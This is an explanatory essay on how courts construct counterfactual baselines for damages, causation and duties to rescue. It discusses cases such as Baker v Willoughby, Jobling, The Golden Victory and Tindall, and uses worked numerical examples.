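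The Court of Appeal accepted this. CMS's *Oil & Gas*, another law firm's note, explains that the sellers were in breach but British Gas had no compensable loss. Lord Justice Males reasoned that a court must assume performance of the obligation as it stood, and that the sellers had no obligation to serve a notice. The result is odd because the court compared British Gas's position with one in which the sellers performed the obligation as it stood, which they could not in fact have done.

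Teng defends the outcome up to a point. A buyer pays partly for the seller to take the risk of being unable to perform, so the court can hold the seller to the promise even if performance was impossible. But this is normally a reason to make the party in breach pay. It fits this case badly because the sellers benefited from the assumption that they had performed, even though performance was impossible.

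The High Court of Australia took a different approach in *Berry v CCL Secure Pty Ltd* (2020), where the defendant had used fraud to end a contract. The court held that such a defendant may try to prove that it would otherwise have ended the contract lawfully, because wrongdoers do not have to pay for losses they did not cause. Teng sees no meaningful difference between ending a contract and varying it, and thinks the two decisions conflict.

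The conflict may be partly explained by the different wrongs. British Gas sued for breach of contract, and the formula in *Robinson v Harman* requires the court to imagine that the contract was performed. In *Berry* the wrong was fraud, and a court can imagine that the contract would still have ended early without it.

Governments have an even greater power to change their duties. In *R (Hemmati) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019), the Home Secretary had detained the claimants unlawfully. The government argued that if it had known this, it would have changed the law and detained them anyway. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument. Detention must have a basis in law that is precise and accessible, and people are entitled to know the rules so that they can make their case under them. (Whether the government would have detained someone under the existing rules is a separate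 question, which arose in *Lumba*.)

One could explain *Hemmati* without any special rule. The Home Secretary had not realised that the detention was unlawful, so the government's argument required the court to assume that she knew this, as well as that the wrong had not happened. Teng tests this explanation with a hypothetical minister whose officials give her two options. She can detain someone under a power that probably exists, or she can make a new regulation first, to be safe. She chooses the first, and the detention turns out to be unlawful. Without the wrong she would clearly have chosen the second, and the court would not have to assume that she knew anything more than she did.

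*Hemmati* still appears to rule this argument out, and that exclusion needs its own justification. Teng compares the government to a chess player who sees that he is losing and changes the rules. He also points out that no private defendant could use such an argument. The second reason seems stronger, because private law otherwise tends to hold the state to the same principles as everyone else.

### Harm the defendant could have done lawfully

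Yelderman (2020), in *Damages for Privileged Harm*, treats many such disputes as a single problem. Privileged harm is harm the defendant was free to cause without paying for it. The term comes from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who gave the example of a man who opens a shop in a village that can support only one, intending to ruin the widow who already has a shop there. He owes her nothing. But if he also spreads lies about her goods, the court has to decide whether he pays for all her lost trade or only for the trade she would have kept against an honest competitor.

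The usual formula for damages suggests the smaller sum, and courts often deduct harm that the defendant was legally free to cause. In a 1902 New Jersey case, a railway's engines made more smoke than careful operation required. The railway had to pay only for the excess, which the court let the jury estimate because nobody could separate the necessary smoke from the unnecessary. In American patent law, an infringer can reduce the damages by showing that it would otherwise have sold a lawful competing product.

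Courts differ on whether to deduct loss that the defendant would have caused lawfully anyway. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a Chicago school had suspended a pupil without a proper hearing after the principal saw him smoking what looked like marijuana. The US Supreme Court held that he could not recover for the suspension itself if a proper hearing would have led to the same result. In *Piacitelli v. Southern Utah State College* (1981), a college had dismissed an employee without following the procedure in the employment contract. The Utah Supreme Court awarded back pay for the period until the college had substantially completed the procedure, even if the college had good grounds for the dismissal. The court reasoned that employers could otherwise ignore the procedure with impunity.

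Yelderman illustrates the effect of the deduction with a factory that pollutes its neighbour's land. Let D(e) be the harm from e units of emissions, and L the level above which the factory is liable. If the factory emits more than L, it owes D(e) − D(L) when the court deducts the harm it could have caused without liability, and D(e) when the court does not. In his example, L is about 15 units and D(L) is about $9.

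| Emissions | Harm to the neighbour | Damages with the deduction | Damages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units (the limit) | $9 | nothing | nothing |
| 17 units | $10 | $1 | $10 |
| 25 units | $19 | $10 | $19 |

If each extra unit earns the factory $1, it profits from going up to about 20 units with the deduction, because it pays only for the additional harm. Without the deduction, going from 15 to 20 units would earn it $5 and cost it more than $9, so it stops at the limit of 15. If a lawsuit costs $10, it is worthwhile for the neighbour to sue only above 25 units with the deduction, but above 17 without it.

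Allowing the deduction in effect makes damages a price for the extra harm, while refusing it makes them a sanction for exceeding the legal limit. Yelderman takes this distinction from the economist Robert Cooter, who argued that prices work better when officials can easily measure the harm, and sanctions when they can more easily tell how people ought to behave. Yelderman therefore doubts that one rule could suit every area of law. The choice matters most when the law permits a lot of harm and the defendant has exceeded the limit only slightly. If the factory became liable at 5 units instead of 15, the deduction would be worth only about $2.

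Refusing the deduction may be good policy, but it is hard to describe as compensation. The neighbour at 17 units receives $10, although lawful emissions would have caused $9 of that harm anyway. The reason for paying her the $9 has to be deterrence or encouraging people to enforce their rights.

Deterrence might explain why *Carey* and *Piacitelli* came out differently. Someone who sues over a constitutional violation can sometimes recover punitive damages and legal fees, so there may be less need to increase compensation to deter violations. But Yelderman concedes that the opposite argument is just as plausible. If those extra remedies exist because constitutional violations are more serious than broken contracts, that could be a reason to refuse the deduction in *Carey* too.

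## Losses with more than one cause, and events that overtake the wrong

Once a court has decided what the defendant would have done instead of committing the wrong, it can ask whether the claimant would have suffered the harm anyway. If so, the wrong did not cause the harm under the but-for test.

*Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1968) is the standard English example. Three night watchmen began vomiting after drinking tea at work and went to a hospital casualty department. The doctor on duty did not examine them and told them through a nurse to go home and see their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge held that the doctor should have seen and admitted him. But Barnett's widow recovered nothing, because the hospital would probably not have identified the poison and given the antidote in time to save him.

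Strassfeld (1992) observes in *If* that courts apply this test every day without much difficulty, usually without spelling out the imagined world behind it. But some judges become nervous when they notice that they are reasoning about events that never happened. In a 1920 American case about a barge that carried no life buoys, the court dismissed as "pure conjecture" the question of whether a buoy would have saved a drowning man. The judge in *Barnett* had an easier task because medical evidence could show how quickly arsenic kills.

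### Two causes that would each have been enough

The but-for test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. In *Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a railway engine started one fire and an unidentified person started another. The two fires met and then burned Kingston's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it, so under the test neither the railway nor the other person caused the loss. The Wisconsin court held the railway liable for the whole loss, but suggested that it might not have been liable if the other fire had come from a natural cause such as lightning.

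In a familiar example that Teng uses, two hunters fire carelessly into a forest at the same moment. One bullet hits C in the head and the other hits him in the heart, and either wound alone would have killed him. Under the but-for test neither hunter caused the death, which is absurd. The law holds both liable, and C's family can collect the full damages from either, though not twice.

The main solution comes from the American legal scholar Richard Wright, who developed an idea of H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, something is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The first hunter's bullet, its clear path and C's position in the forest were together enough to kill C, and without the bullet, the other two would not have been. The second bullet is not in this set, so it doesn't matter that it would have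 killed him too. The same reasoning makes the second hunter's shot a cause as well.

Wright's test also handles cases where one event causes the loss before another can. Suppose someone poisons C's tea, but a gunman kills C before the poison takes effect. The poison could complete a sufficient set only if C were still alive when it began to work. He was not, so the gunman alone caused the death. This is the right answer, but reaching it through the test requires knowing a good deal about how poison kills.

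The philosopher Michael Moore thinks that counterfactual tests have more fundamental problems. *For What Must We Pay?* (Moore, 2003) examines the common view that people are responsible only for bad states of affairs that would not have existed without their actions. Fumerton's reply, *Moore, Causation, Counterfactuals, and Responsibility* (2003), summarises Moore's case and agrees with much of it. One objection is that counterfactual theories have never dealt well with forestalled causes like the poison. Another is that they confuse causes with things that merely accompany them. A falling barometer, for example, reliably precedes a storm but does not cause it. A third is that, unless these theories stipulate that causes come first, they can make a present event the cause of a past one.

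Defenders of the counterfactual theory could say that the hunters' case has a single cause, the fact that one hunter or the other fired, because C would have lived if neither had. Moore argues that this breaks a rule of logic by making "X or Y" a cause when neither X nor Y is one. Fumerton replies that there is no contradiction. If neither X nor Y caused the death, then it is false that one of them did, but the fact that X or Y happened could still have caused it. The reply seems logically correct, but it is not much use to a court, which has to give judgment against a hunter, because it still doesn't make either hunter's shot a cause of the death.

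Fumerton adds that what would have happened depends partly on what the speaker keeps fixed, a difficulty that affects damages as much as causation. Suppose a piece of metal was not heated and did not expand. If we hold constant the law that metal expands when heated, it would have expanded if someone had heated it. But if we also hold constant the fact that it did not expand, we have to conclude that, if heated, it would not have been metal. In conversation the choice of what to keep fixed is usually obvious, but in a disputed lawsuit it may take a legal rule to settle it.

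Moore accepts that courts may still use counterfactuals to decide responsibility, provided they admit that what difference someone's conduct made is a separate question from what it caused. In practice the law addresses both questions. The American Restatement on physical and emotional harm, published in 2010, treats each of two simultaneous sufficient causes as a factual cause, even if the other is innocent, but leaves open what the damages should be. Wright's test also leaves this open, because it shows that the railway's fire burned Kingston's timber, but Kingston would have been no better off without that fire.

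### Causing an injury and owing for it

*Dillon v Twin State Gas & Electric Co* (1932), a New Hampshire case, separates the two questions. A boy of fourteen was sitting on a bridge girder when he lost his balance. He grabbed an electric wire to save himself, and the current killed him. The company's wire had clearly caused his death. But the court said that if he would otherwise have fallen to his death, the company owed only for any pain he felt from the shock. If the fall would have crippled him instead, the company owed only the value of a crippled boy's future earnings. So if he could have earned 1,000 a year in good health and 400 after such a fall, the company owed for 400 a year. The boy is like Feinberg's taxi passenger with a ticket for a doomed plane, except that the boy was already falling.

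Existing damage reduces an award in the same way. In *Performance Cars v Abraham* (1961), a driver hit a car that already needed a respray because of an earlier collision. The owner had failed to recover the cost from the first driver and sued the second, but lost, because the same respray would repair both sets of damage and the second collision had added nothing to the cost. Teng cites *Davies v Bridgend* (2024), a more recent decision to the same effect. Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, had spread from a council's land and reduced the value of a neighbour's property before the council committed any wrong. The council's later failure to deal with it did not reduce the value further, so the UK Supreme Court awarded nothing for the lost value.

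A weakness that has not yet caused any trouble is harder to deal with. In *Athey v Leonati* (1996), a claimant with a history of back problems was in two car accidents and then herniated a disc while stretching at a gym. The trial judge thought the accidents had contributed 25 per cent to the injury and awarded 25 per cent of the damages. The Supreme Court of Canada awarded the full amount because the accidents were a cause of the herniation, and a court does not reduce damages merely because the claimant's weak back was another cause.

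The court distinguished the "thin skull" rule from the "crumbling skull" rule. Under the first, the defendant pays in full for an injury that is unexpectedly severe because the claimant was vulnerable. The second applies where the claimant's condition was already getting worse, or there was a measurable risk that it would. The defendant pays only for the extra damage, because the decline was part of the claimant's original position. Athey recovered everything because the trial judge had not found a measurable risk that his disc would have herniated without the accidents.

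### The pedestrian and the robbers

In all these cases the other cause came before the wrong or at the same time. If it comes after the wrong but before the trial (a supervening event), the court has to decide whether to include it in the baseline. The House of Lords has answered this in two ways.

In *Baker v Willoughby* (1969), a car hit a man crossing a road in September 1964, leaving his left ankle permanently stiff. He then tried several kinds of work, some of them too heavy for him. In November 1967, while he was sorting scrap metal, two men tried to rob him and one shot him in the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. At the trial over the car accident three months later, the judge valued the original injury at £1,600 and awarded £1,200, because the pedestrian had been a quarter to blame.

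The driver argued that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting. His barrister said that the injured man still could not run, but now because he had lost the injured leg. The trial judge called this argument more ingenious than attractive. The Court of Appeal accepted it, but the House of Lords unanimously restored the original award.

Lord Reid reasoned that the law compensates people for the losses an injury causes, not for the injury itself. This man had lost the ability to move freely and earn as before, and the shooting had not restored any of that ability. His disability now had two causes, and the driver was still responsible for one of them. Lord Reid would have reduced the damages only if the later event had lessened the disability or shortened the time he would suffer from it, as an early death would.

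Lord Pearson found the driver's argument "formidable" but thought it led to obvious injustice. The robbers took their victim as they found him, already lame, so they owed only for the additional harm. If the driver's liability ended with the shooting, nobody would owe anything for the stiff ankle after that date. The Court of Appeal had tried to close this gap by making the robbers liable for the damages their victim could no longer recover from the driver. Lord Pearson thought that loss too remote. In any case, a claim against the robbers would not help a victim if they were never found or had no money.

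### The worker who fell ill

The claimant in *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981) slipped at work in January 1973 and injured his back. By 1976 he was fit only for a desk job. That year he developed myelopathy, a spinal cord disease unrelated to the accident, and by the end of the year he could not work at all. In 1979 the trial judge followed *Baker* and awarded £6,825 for earnings lost after the disease had disabled him. This was half his earnings for the period, because the back injury alone would have halved them. The House of Lords agreed with the Court of Appeal that he should receive none of it.

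Lord Wilberforce doubted Lord Reid's theory of two concurrent causes because it would apply equally to disease. Lord Reid had said that a month in bed with an unrelated illness would not reduce the damages. Lord Wilberforce preferred an argument from the "vicissitudes" of life. When courts estimate future earnings, they deduct for the chance that illness would have shortened the claimant's career anyway. If the illness has happened by the trial, the court should use what it knows instead of guessing.

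Lord Wilberforce admitted that the argument was partly circular, because deducting for possible illness is fair only if actual illness counts. He was unwilling to state a general rule. Insurance, sickness benefit and the public fund for victims of crime all affected who actually bore the loss, and in *Baker* the judges had ignored the possibility that the man could claim from that fund. He accepted the results of both cases without relying on a single logical principle to explain them.

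### Both rules on one timeline

Suppose a claimant earns 30,000 a year and has twenty working years left. The defendant injures her, and her earnings fall to 20,000, a loss of 10,000 a year. At the end of year 3, a second event leaves her unable to work at all. The trial is at the end of year 5. The figures below leave out interest and the usual deductions for risk and early payment.

| Second event | First defendant pays | Robber owes | Loss nobody owes |
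|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, as in *Baker* | 200,000 | 340,000 | nothing |
| Robbery, if the driver's argument had won | 30,000 | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Disease, as in *Jobling* | 30,000 | – | 510,000 |
| Disease, if *Baker* had applied | 200,000 | – | 340,000 |

The timing of the trial also matters. If the disease appeared in year 7, a court trying the case in year 5 would not know about it and would award 200,000 less a deduction for risk. The defendant could not normally reclaim the money later.

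According to Teng, *Baker* and *Jobling* differ because the baseline excludes other wrongs but includes natural events. This rule is one of his exceptions to the usual comparison, and he calls the result a curated counterfactual. He defends it mainly with Lord Pearson's argument that two wrongs should not combine to leave the victim without a remedy. Without the rule, a person who committed both wrongs could use each as a defence to the other. And if the second wrong never took place, the defendant would benefit from an act for which nobody could be sued.

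The explanation fits the results, but the exclusion is sometimes unnecessary. Had the first defendant never injured the claimant, the robber would have disabled a healthy worker and owed her 510,000 instead of 340,000. The first wrong therefore cost her 30,000 in earnings and 170,000 in damages from the robber, a total of 200,000. So an ordinary comparison with what would have happened without the first wrong produces the *Baker* figure, as long as the robber can pay. This comparison also explains why disease is different, since nobody owes damages for a disease that arises naturally.

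If the robber has no money, the ordinary comparison gives the claimant only 30,000, and she needs Teng's exclusion to recover the other 170,000. The exclusion is also hardest to defend as compensation in this case, because without the first injury the robber would still have disabled her and she would have had nobody worth suing. Making the first defendant pay the 170,000 therefore leaves her better off than she would have been without his wrong. The better justification is that a wrongdoer should not save money because a criminal later injured the same person.

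The line between wrongs and natural events can also be hard to draw. Lord Wilberforce asked how a court could decide whether a later event was the fault of someone who was not before it. A disabling illness, for example, might turn out to be a doctor's fault. The distinction is also inconsistent with the English cases on damaged property. Under *Coles v Hetherton*, a court ignores what happens to a car after the collision, whether or not anyone is to blame.

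The *Kuwait Airways* litigation extended the exclusion to a wrong that never happened. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Iraqi government had Kuwait Airways' aircraft flown to Iraq. It then passed a resolution that purported to dissolve the airline and transfer its assets to Iraqi Airways, the Law Gazette reports. Six of the ten aircraft in dispute went to Iran, which impounded and later returned them. The other four were destroyed. Kuwait Airways sued Iraqi Airways for conversion, the tort of dealing with someone else's goods as if they were one's own. The trial judge applied the but-for test and held that Kuwait Airways would have suffered the same losses anyway.

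In 2002 the House of Lords refused to let Iraqi Airways rely on the likelihood that the Iraqi state would otherwise have kept the aircraft, since that too would have been wrongful. Teng notes that the judges gave reasons specific to conversion. The rule makes particular sense there, because otherwise anyone who bought stolen goods could say that the thief would have kept them, and the owner could recover only from the thief. Kuwait Airways lost its claim for the four destroyed aircraft on causation, however. It later argued that this ruling had been obtained by fraud, in the action that led to the High Court's judgment in *Kuwait Airways Corp v Iraqi Airways Corp* (2005).

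### The new American Restatement

Section 12 of the new Restatement on tort remedies addresses the question that the 2010 Restatement left open. Members of the American Law Institute approved it in 2023 as part of a longer draft. Shortly before the vote, the law professor Anthony Sebok analysed an earlier version in a talk, published as Sebok (2024), *Damages*, and found a rule for three of the four possible combinations.

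| | The other cause is also a tort | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both strike at the same time | Each wrongdoer is liable for the loss, subject to sharing it between them | No position |
| The other cause strikes later, before trial | The first wrongdoer goes on paying, and the second does not pay for the same loss | The wrongdoer pays only up to the innocent event |

The lower row amounts to *Baker* and *Jobling*. The gap is a careless fire that merges with one started by lightning. According to Sebok, the drafters saw two conflicting principles. Wrongdoers must repair all the natural consequences of what they do, but they need not pay for something nature would have done anyway. The drafters thought the two equally strong and declined to choose. Under the 2010 Restatement, the careless fire is therefore a cause, but section 12 does not settle how much the careless party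 owes.

Sebok is unhappy with both rules in the lower row. He imagines a basketball player with five years left on a contract worth $1 million a year. A careless cyclist ends his career, and a year later, the day before the trial, a careless doctor inflicts an injury that would also have ended it. The cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if a disease, not the doctor, had caused the second injury. Sebok sees no reason for the difference. The reason may be that, without the cyclist, the player would have had a $4 million claim against the doctor.

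His objection to the rule for innocent events is more troubling. Most of the decisions the draft relies on concern claimants who died before trial, and a dead person has no further earnings to lose. But suppose someone carelessly blinds an airline pilot, and a year later she catches a disease that would have blinded her anyway. The rule ends her damages for lost earnings at that point because the airline would have dismissed her. Yet the dismissal is hypothetical, and another passage of the draft tells courts not to cut off actual losses because of hypothetical events.

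Sebok then gives an example that doesn't involve earnings. A defendant's carelessness leaves a woman unable to have children, and a year later a disease would have done the same. Under the rule, the defendant owes her for only that year, although she will live with the loss for the rest of her life. Sebok would compensate her for the lifetime, though he concedes that he has no airtight argument for it. His example shows how harsh the rule can be, but a lifetime award would make the defendant pay for years in which she would have been infertile anyway.

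### Later events in contract

The same problem arises in contract when a later event would have made the broken promise worth less. *Golden Strait Corp. v. Nippon Yusen Kubishka Kaisha* (2007), usually called *The Golden Victory* after the ship, concerned a charter that had to run until at least December 2005. The charterers returned the ship four years early, in December 2001. The contract allowed them to cancel if war broke out in the Gulf. War broke out in March 2003, before an arbitrator had assessed the damages, and he found that the charterers would then have cancelled. The House of Lords held by three to two that the owners could recover nothing for the period after the war began.

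Suppose the early return cost the owners 1,000 a month. On the majority's approach, they recover for about 15 months, or 15,000. If the court ignored the war, they would recover for about 48 months, or 48,000. A buyer valuing the charter in December 2001 might have put the chance of a war ending it after 15 months at one in ten. The charter would then have been worth nine-tenths of 48,000 plus one-tenth of 15,000, which is 44,700.

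Lord Bingham, in dissent, wanted something close to this last figure, because the charter had nearly four years to run when the owners lost it. He added that if the charterers had paid the damages promptly, the parties would have settled the matter well before the war. Contracts, he said, are made to be performed, so it was no objection that breaking one might be expensive. He was concerned with certainty, because businesses want to know what a breach will cost so that they can settle and move on. Steamship Mutual's *A Blow for Certainty in Commercial Affairs?*, a ship insurer's note on the case, reports that practitioners and scholars had been divided over the right date for assessing damages.

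The majority thought it more important to measure the real loss accurately, as the trade magazine Building explains. Their view fits the counterfactual baseline, while Lord Bingham's resembles a historical one with a deduction for known risks. The charterers saved a great deal because the dispute was still unresolved when the war began, so his point about prompt payment is a good one. But full damages would have paid the owners for more than two and a half years after the war would have ended the charter.

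The decision can also be reconciled with *British Gas v Shell*, in which the Court of Appeal refused to assume that the sellers had given notice under a contractual power to reduce their obligations. The buyer there wanted the court to substitute that notice for the promised performance. In *The Golden Victory*, the court assumed that the charterers had performed and then asked how long the contract would have lasted.

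The UK Supreme Court confirmed the majority's approach in *Bunge SA v Nidera BV* (2015), which concerned a sale of Russian wheat for shipment in late August 2010. On 5 August, Russia announced an embargo on wheat exports from the 15th. Gatehouse Law's *No Loss, No Damages* (2015) recounts that the sellers told the buyers on the 9th that the contract was at an end. The sellers were in breach because they acted too soon, when Russia might still have lifted the embargo. But Russia kept the embargo, so the sellers could not have shipped the wheat and the contract would have ended without liability. The buyers claimed about $3 million but recovered no substantial damages.

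The court rejected the buyers' argument that *The Golden Victory* applied only to contracts performed over a period and not to a single sale, seeing no reason for this limit. It also rejected their argument that a damages clause in the grain trade's standard form displaced the ordinary rule. The court accepted that commercial certainty matters but said that it could rarely justify substantial damages for someone who had lost nothing (quoted in a case note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, 2015). Parties who value certainty more highly can still agree to take what Lord Sumption called "the rough with the smooth" and fix damages without regard to later events (UKSC Blog, *Case Comment*).

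## Failing to help, and why it is usually not a wrong

The but-for test does not distinguish between killing someone and letting them die. Suppose a man is drowning off a pier, and a stranger who could easily throw him a lifebelt stands and watches. The man would have lived if the stranger had thrown it. If someone had pushed him in, he would also have lived but for the push. Yet at common law the person who pushed him is liable for his death, while the stranger owes nothing.

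A well-known example is *Yania v Bigan* (1959), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case. Bigan ran a strip mine and asked Yania, who ran another, to help him start a pump in a trench holding eight to ten feet of water. Yania jumped in from a bank at least 16 feet high and drowned. His widow alleged that Bigan had taunted him into jumping and then did nothing to save him. The court dismissed her claim. It held that Bigan's words did not make him responsible for the jump, because Yania was a sane adult who could see the danger. It also held that Bigan had no legal duty to rescue Yania just because he saw him in the water, though it said he had a moral duty to do so.

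Simons (2024), in *The Role of Tort Theory in the Third Restatement of Torts*, uses rescue to show how legal rules can differ from moral ones. Ordinary morality may well require a person to make an easy rescue, but judges also have to consider whether a rule is clear, whether they can apply it consistently and how far the state should coerce people.

Negligence, the tort of causing harm by carelessness, requires a duty to take care. The court in *Yania* found no duty, so it didn't need to ask whether a rope would have saved Yania. Without a duty there is no wrong, so there is no way to compare what happened with what would have happened without the wrong. But judges make an earlier comparison, with its own baseline, to decide whether there was a duty.

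### Making matters worse

Lawyers traditionally call harmful action misfeasance and failure to act nonfeasance. A pure omission is a failure to protect someone from a danger that one did not create. These terms can be confusing because much careless action includes an omission. A driver who parks on a hill without applying the handbrake has failed to do something, but he is clearly liable if the car rolls into another one.

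English judges now prefer to ask whether the defendant made matters worse or merely failed to make them better. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows of the UK Supreme Court explained that the court decides this by imagining that the defendant "had done nothing at all", not even starting the activity, and asking whether the claimant would then have been better off. The driver made matters worse because, if he had never set out, there would have been no car on the hill.

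A defendant has made matters worse only if the claimant is worse off than if the defendant had never been involved. The claimant may be worse off than if the defendant had helped with reasonable care, but that difference, however large, is irrelevant unless the defendant had a duty to help.

In *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941), a high tide broke through a sea wall and flooded the claimants' land. A public board repaired the wall so badly that the flood lasted 178 days, when a competent repair would have taken 14. The House of Lords awarded nothing for the extra 164 days, because the land would have suffered just as much if the board had stayed away. The board would have been liable if its work had flooded more land or made the flood last longer than it would have without any repairs.

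The Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to three fire brigades in *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997). One brigade turned off a building's sprinklers, and the fire spread and destroyed the building. Another left after a fire without checking the neighbouring premises, where a fire later broke out. The third could not find enough working hydrants to save a chapel. Only the first brigade was liable. It could have escaped liability by proving that the building would have burned down even if the brigade had never come, but it could not do so.

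The court thought it would be strange if a rescuer who was free to stay away had to compensate a drowning man's family for a careless attempt, when the man would have drowned without it. This is hard to dispute if rescuers really are free to stay away, but most people would question whether a fire brigade is.

The baseline in *Tindall* is consistent with the one Lord Leggatt later proposed in *Rukhadze*, where he said that a court should imagine the speeding motorist at 30 mph, not at home. The two baselines are used for different questions. Imagining the motorist at home shows that his driving created the danger to the pedestrian, so he had a duty to drive carefully. Once that duty is established, the court can imagine him at 30 mph to see whether his breach made any difference. The smallest-change test could not settle whether he had a duty, because it assumes that he did.

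### Councils and the police

In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), Mrs Wise pulled out of a junction and hit Mr Stovin's motorcycle. A bank of earth had blocked her view. The council knew that the junction was dangerous and had planned to have the bank removed, but let the matter drop. The trial judge held Mrs Wise 70 per cent to blame and the council 30 per cent. The House of Lords held by three to two that the council was not liable, because its fault was an omission.

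In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), a council had painted the word "slow" on the road before a sharp crest, but the marking had disappeared by the time of the claimant's accident years later. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to repaint it. Without the marking, the road was as it had been before the council painted it.

The police have the same protection. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2015), a woman called 999 and said her former partner had threatened to come back and kill her. The police gave the call a lower priority than it needed. About fifteen minutes later she called again, and the operator heard a scream. She was dead when officers arrived. The Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim by five to two. Lord Toulson said it does not follow from the failure of a public system of protection that the public should also pay for harm done by someone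 else.

By contrast, the Supreme Court held the police liable in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Two officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street in Huddersfield, and in the struggle the men knocked over a frail woman of 76 and fell on top of her. The lower courts had ruled against her, the trial judge because he thought the police were immune from such claims. Goudkamp and Nolan (2023) explain in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* that the leading judgment also rejected the long search for a general test of when a duty of care exists. Judges should start from precedent, which already made people responsible for injuries they carelessly cause.

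The two results fit the baseline. Without the police, Mrs Robinson would have walked on unhurt, while the woman in *Michael* would still have died. But the baseline has little to do with how serious the failure was. Most people would probably think it worse to mishandle a call from someone in fear of her life than to misjudge when to make an arrest.

### The icy road in *Tindall*

At about 4.30 on a March morning in 2014, Martin Kendall's car skidded on black ice on the A413 in Buckinghamshire and rolled into a ditch. He had gritted roads for ten years and understood the danger. Though in pain, he waved at passing traffic to slow or stop it. He then called the police and told them about the ice. He did not try to stop any more cars during the 13-minute call.

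Three officers arrived just after 5 o'clock, all aware of the ice. One put a "police slow" sign on one side of the road and another swept up the debris. The third asked for a gritting lorry without saying it was urgent. An ambulance took Kendall to hospital. At 5.26 the officers left and took their sign. About twenty minutes later another driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both drivers died.

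Mrs Tindall sued the police, arguing that they had made the road more dangerous than if they had never come, because Kendall would otherwise have gone on warning drivers. For the purposes of the appeal, the police accepted that he would have done so, since they wanted the court to dismiss the claim without a trial.

The court did not hold the removal of the sign against the police. It compared the road with how it would have been if they had never come, and there would have been no sign then either. A historical baseline would have made the removal look harmful, because the road was more dangerous just after they took the sign down than just before.

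A person who drives away another rescuer may have a duty to help. The UK Supreme Court adopted this rule from a textbook by Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw, who call it the interference principle. If A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help to avoid harm, and A has done something to put off or prevent someone else from helping, A must take reasonable steps to give B that help. The judges saw such interference as one way of making matters worse. Turning away someone who would have protected the claimant leaves the claimant worse off, just as turning off a sprinkler would.

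The Supreme Court also said that a 1997 decision about a coastguard was wrong. The coastguard had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area during a search for canoeists, and four children died. The trial judge thought it nonsensical to hold the coastguard liable for misdirecting the navy's helicopter but not its own. The Supreme Court disagreed because the navy was a separate body. If the coastguard had not existed, its own helicopter would not have come, but the navy's might have found the children sooner. The distinction follows from the baseline, although the harm to the children would have been the same in either case.

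Mrs Tindall still lost. The court accepted that Kendall stopped warning other drivers because the police had arrived, even though no officer told him to stop, and that he reasonably expected them to deal with the ice. But nothing showed that the police knew or should have known that he had been giving warnings or would have continued. To them he was "a victim, not a rescuer". The court also rejected an argument that the police had taken control of the danger, because the officers had done nothing about the ice.

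*Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, a case note, criticises the court's reasoning but not the result. What the police knew affects whether they could have foreseen making matters worse, but not whether they did so. By including knowledge in the definition of interference, the court made it possible to think that people who unknowingly displace a rescuer have not made matters worse. The note warns that judges might then treat a more foreseeable risk as a more harmful act. This criticism seems right, because on the facts the court assumed, the officers left drivers in more danger than if they had stayed at the station, and only their ignorance of Kendall's efforts protected them from liability.

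### When there is a duty to help

In an article that English judges often quote, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel list four reasons why someone might have to protect another person from a danger they did not create: they have taken on responsibility for that person, they have prevented someone else from helping, they have special control over the danger, or their status requires it. After *Tindall*, preventing help is no longer really an exception to the rule that failing to help is not a wrong, because it is a way of making matters worse. Under *Michael*, police officers do not owe such a duty simply because of their status.

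The American Restatement on physical and emotional harm starts from the rule that people who have not created a risk have no duty of care, then sets out a longer list of exceptions. A statute may impose a duty to help. People who create a continuing danger, even without fault, must try to reduce it. Those who take charge of a helpless person must take reasonable care of them. Someone who undertakes to protect another person must do so carefully if carelessness would leave that person in more danger than if there had been no undertaking, or if someone is relying on it.

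Other duties come from special relationships with the person in danger. The Restatement lists carriers and passengers, innkeepers and guests, businesses and their visitors, employers and employees, schools and pupils, landlords and tenants, and custodians and the people they hold. It also imposes duties on people such as parents, custodians, employers and mental-health professionals when they have a special relationship with someone dangerous.

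This last category owes much to *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the man, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned her or her parents. He killed her two months later. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who know or should know that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, possibly by giving a warning. A dissenting judge objected that patients who could not rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment, which might lead to more violence, but the majority thought the risk to the victim mattered more.

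In each of these situations, the duty changes the baseline from the defendant being absent to the defendant doing what the duty required.

| Reason for the duty | Example | What the court imagines instead |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the danger | A lorry sheds its load through no fault of the driver | The driver warns the traffic |
| Assuming responsibility | An ambulance service repeatedly says that an ambulance is coming | The ambulance arrives in reasonable time |
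| Control over a third party | Prison officers take young offenders to an island, where seven escape and damage a yacht | The officers supervise them properly |
| Relationship with the victim | A hotel guest collapses in the lobby | The staff call for help at once |

In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor called an ambulance at 4.25 for a woman having an asthma attack. It came at 5.05, after two more calls and two more assurances, and the delay left her with brain damage. She would have won on either baseline, because without the assurances someone would have driven her to hospital in time. But if no car had been available, the service would have left her no worse off than if it had not existed, and her claim would have depended on its promise to come.

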